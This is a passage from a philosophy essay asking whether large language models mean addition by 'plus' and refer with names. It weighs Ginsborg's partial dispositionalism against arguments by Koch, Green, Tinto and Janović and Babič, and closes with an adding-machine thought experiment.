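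Ginsborg would disagree about what meaning requires instead. If Sita's "bat" means the animal because of a thought about flying animals, the sceptic can ask what makes it a thought about flying animals. She would also deny that every word needs an intention behind it, since on her view the attitude accompanies a response and doesn't produce it. If a model did have this attitude, its dispositions could settle which kind of bat it meant, since after producing "a bat is a mammal" it would go on to write about wings and insects, not cricket.

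But one of their arguments is a problem for the dispositional half of Ginsborg's account. Suppose the same training text had been written by people whose language had the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. The model would plausibly have learned the same weights. A model trained only on text is disposed to put "green" near certain other words, whereas the child in Ginsborg's example is disposed to say "green" when she sees green things.

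The difficulty affects "plus" too. In a footnote to *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg follows Kripke in taking for granted the meanings of all signs except those for addition. This is reasonable for a speaker who can count out 125 marbles but less so for a text-only model, because anyone who doubts that the model means addition by "plus" will also doubt that it means a number by "125". The difficulty is smaller for a model that also learns from images, at least with "green".

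Koch is more optimistic in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. He assumes that models have no mental states, but argues that the names in their outputs still refer to things. His argument starts from Kripke's causal theory of reference. Imagine that Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. The only thing she has heard about Obama is false, but she can now talk about him because she has joined a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

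Kripke adds that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't talking about the emperor. Koch thinks this intention matters because it keeps later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones, and that a model's design can do the same. Training makes the model use names as they are used in its training text, so they keep their reference. He extends the argument to some other words, including those for natural and social kinds.

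Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a difficulty for a related proposal, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with that name. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of a model's information, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score. Koch could answer that the conversation links the name to the customer.

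In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green thinks Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial and offers a more direct argument. It relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words with a certain grammar. If you say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence made up of a noun and a verb, your words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meaning. He leaves open whether the models understand them.

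A partial dispositionalist can accept both conclusions, because they concern what words mean in a language, while her analysis concerns what a speaker means by them. You can utter a true Swahili sentence that means the dog barks without meaning that by it yourself. Green's test identifies a sensitivity to grammar that models have and a parrot presumably lacks, but this sensitivity isn't a sense that one's response fits.

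She would question Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as in their training texts. For "Obama", a chain of earlier uses may settle what counts as using the word in the same way. But a finite body of text containing "plus" fits some variant of quaddition as well as addition, so it doesn't settle what counts as going on in the same way.

Tinto, in *Beyond Observable Performance*, also starts from Kripke, but she is less optimistic than Koch or Green. She takes meaning to rest on public normative practices, not on inner mental facts. On her view, performing well isn't enough to make a system linguistically competent. It must also take part in the practices of a linguistic community, which requires being open to sanction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a machine can produce sequences that match the rule of addition without following it, because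 following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

A partial dispositionalist would agree that good performance isn't enough. But she would object, as she would to Brandom, that the relevant norms are natural and not social.

It is also unclear what being open to sanction involves. Annotators already mark a model's responses as better or worse, and training changes the model accordingly. If this counts as sanction, chat models are open to it, and so is a parrot whose trainer withholds a nut. If a speaker must also be able to recognise that she deserved the correction, models may not qualify. But the requirement then includes something very like a sense of appropriateness, and this sense, rather than the community, may be what separates speakers from parrots.

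Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, ask whether chatbots support the view that use constitutes meaning. They work with Paul Horwich's version, on which a word gets its meaning from an idealised law that people regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. A chatbot doesn't follow rules explicitly, by knowing and applying them. It might follow them implicitly, without knowing that it does, or it might only behave as if it followed them, just as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity.

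At first sight, chatbots satisfy Horwich's condition for implicit rule-following, because their use of most words matches the community's almost perfectly. Horwich also considers requiring an ability to correct oneself by acting against one's first inclination, but he doubts it is necessary. Janović and Babič think a chatbot's ability to do this is severely limited, because it revises an answer only when someone prompts it to. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer no longer seem to need such prompting, since they often abandon a calculation halfway and start again without being asked.

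Janović and Babič suggest in a note that training gives a model a kind of immunity against breaking rules, whereas a human learner also learns to react when somebody breaks one. They conclude that chatbots can't simply count as an argument for Horwich's theory. But they wonder whether understanding and normative attitudes are indispensable to meaning.

A partial dispositionalist agrees with Horwich that a speaker can follow a rule without first grasping it. She disagrees with his view, roughly, that we think we ought to use words in the usual way because doing so helps us communicate. Ginsborg's "ought" doesn't depend on what a speaker hopes to achieve. A partial dispositionalist can treat self-correction as evidence, since someone who takes back the answer "115" may no longer find it fitting. But self-correction could also be just one more disposition.

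### If behaviour were enough

Suppose a system counts as finding its responses appropriate if an internal state tracks whether each response continues its earlier uses, and leads the system to defend or withdraw that response when someone challenges it. Some future chat model might well meet this condition, but so might a simple adding machine. After displaying "115", the machine could add the numbers again on a second circuit. If someone then pressed a button marked "Are you sure?", it would repeat or replace its answer, depending on the second result. By this definition, the machine would find its answers appropriate, and it would mean addition by its plus key.

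We could rule out the machine by adding requirements, for example that the state must also work for new words. But, as with the parrot, each requirement only adds another disposition, and Ginsborg's account becomes a complicated version of reductive dispositionalism.

Her salt objection to that view would then apply to her own view as well. When the machine's two circuits produce different results, nothing so far makes either result the one the machine *ought* to have displayed. We can say it should have displayed "125" because we know what the machine is for, but this "ought" comes from us.

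A philosopher who thinks every mental state consists in what it does would accept this result for children as well as for machines. Ginsborg can't accept it, because she takes the attitude to be irreducible, and giving up that claim would leave her on the reductive side of Miller's dilemma.

If Ginsborg says instead that behaviour is only evidence of the attitude, she needs to explain why it is better evidence in the child's case than in the model's. Children's likeness to us is a good reason to attribute the attitude to them. This reason doesn't extend to language models, which are built and trained very differently, but the difference doesn't show that they lack the attitude.
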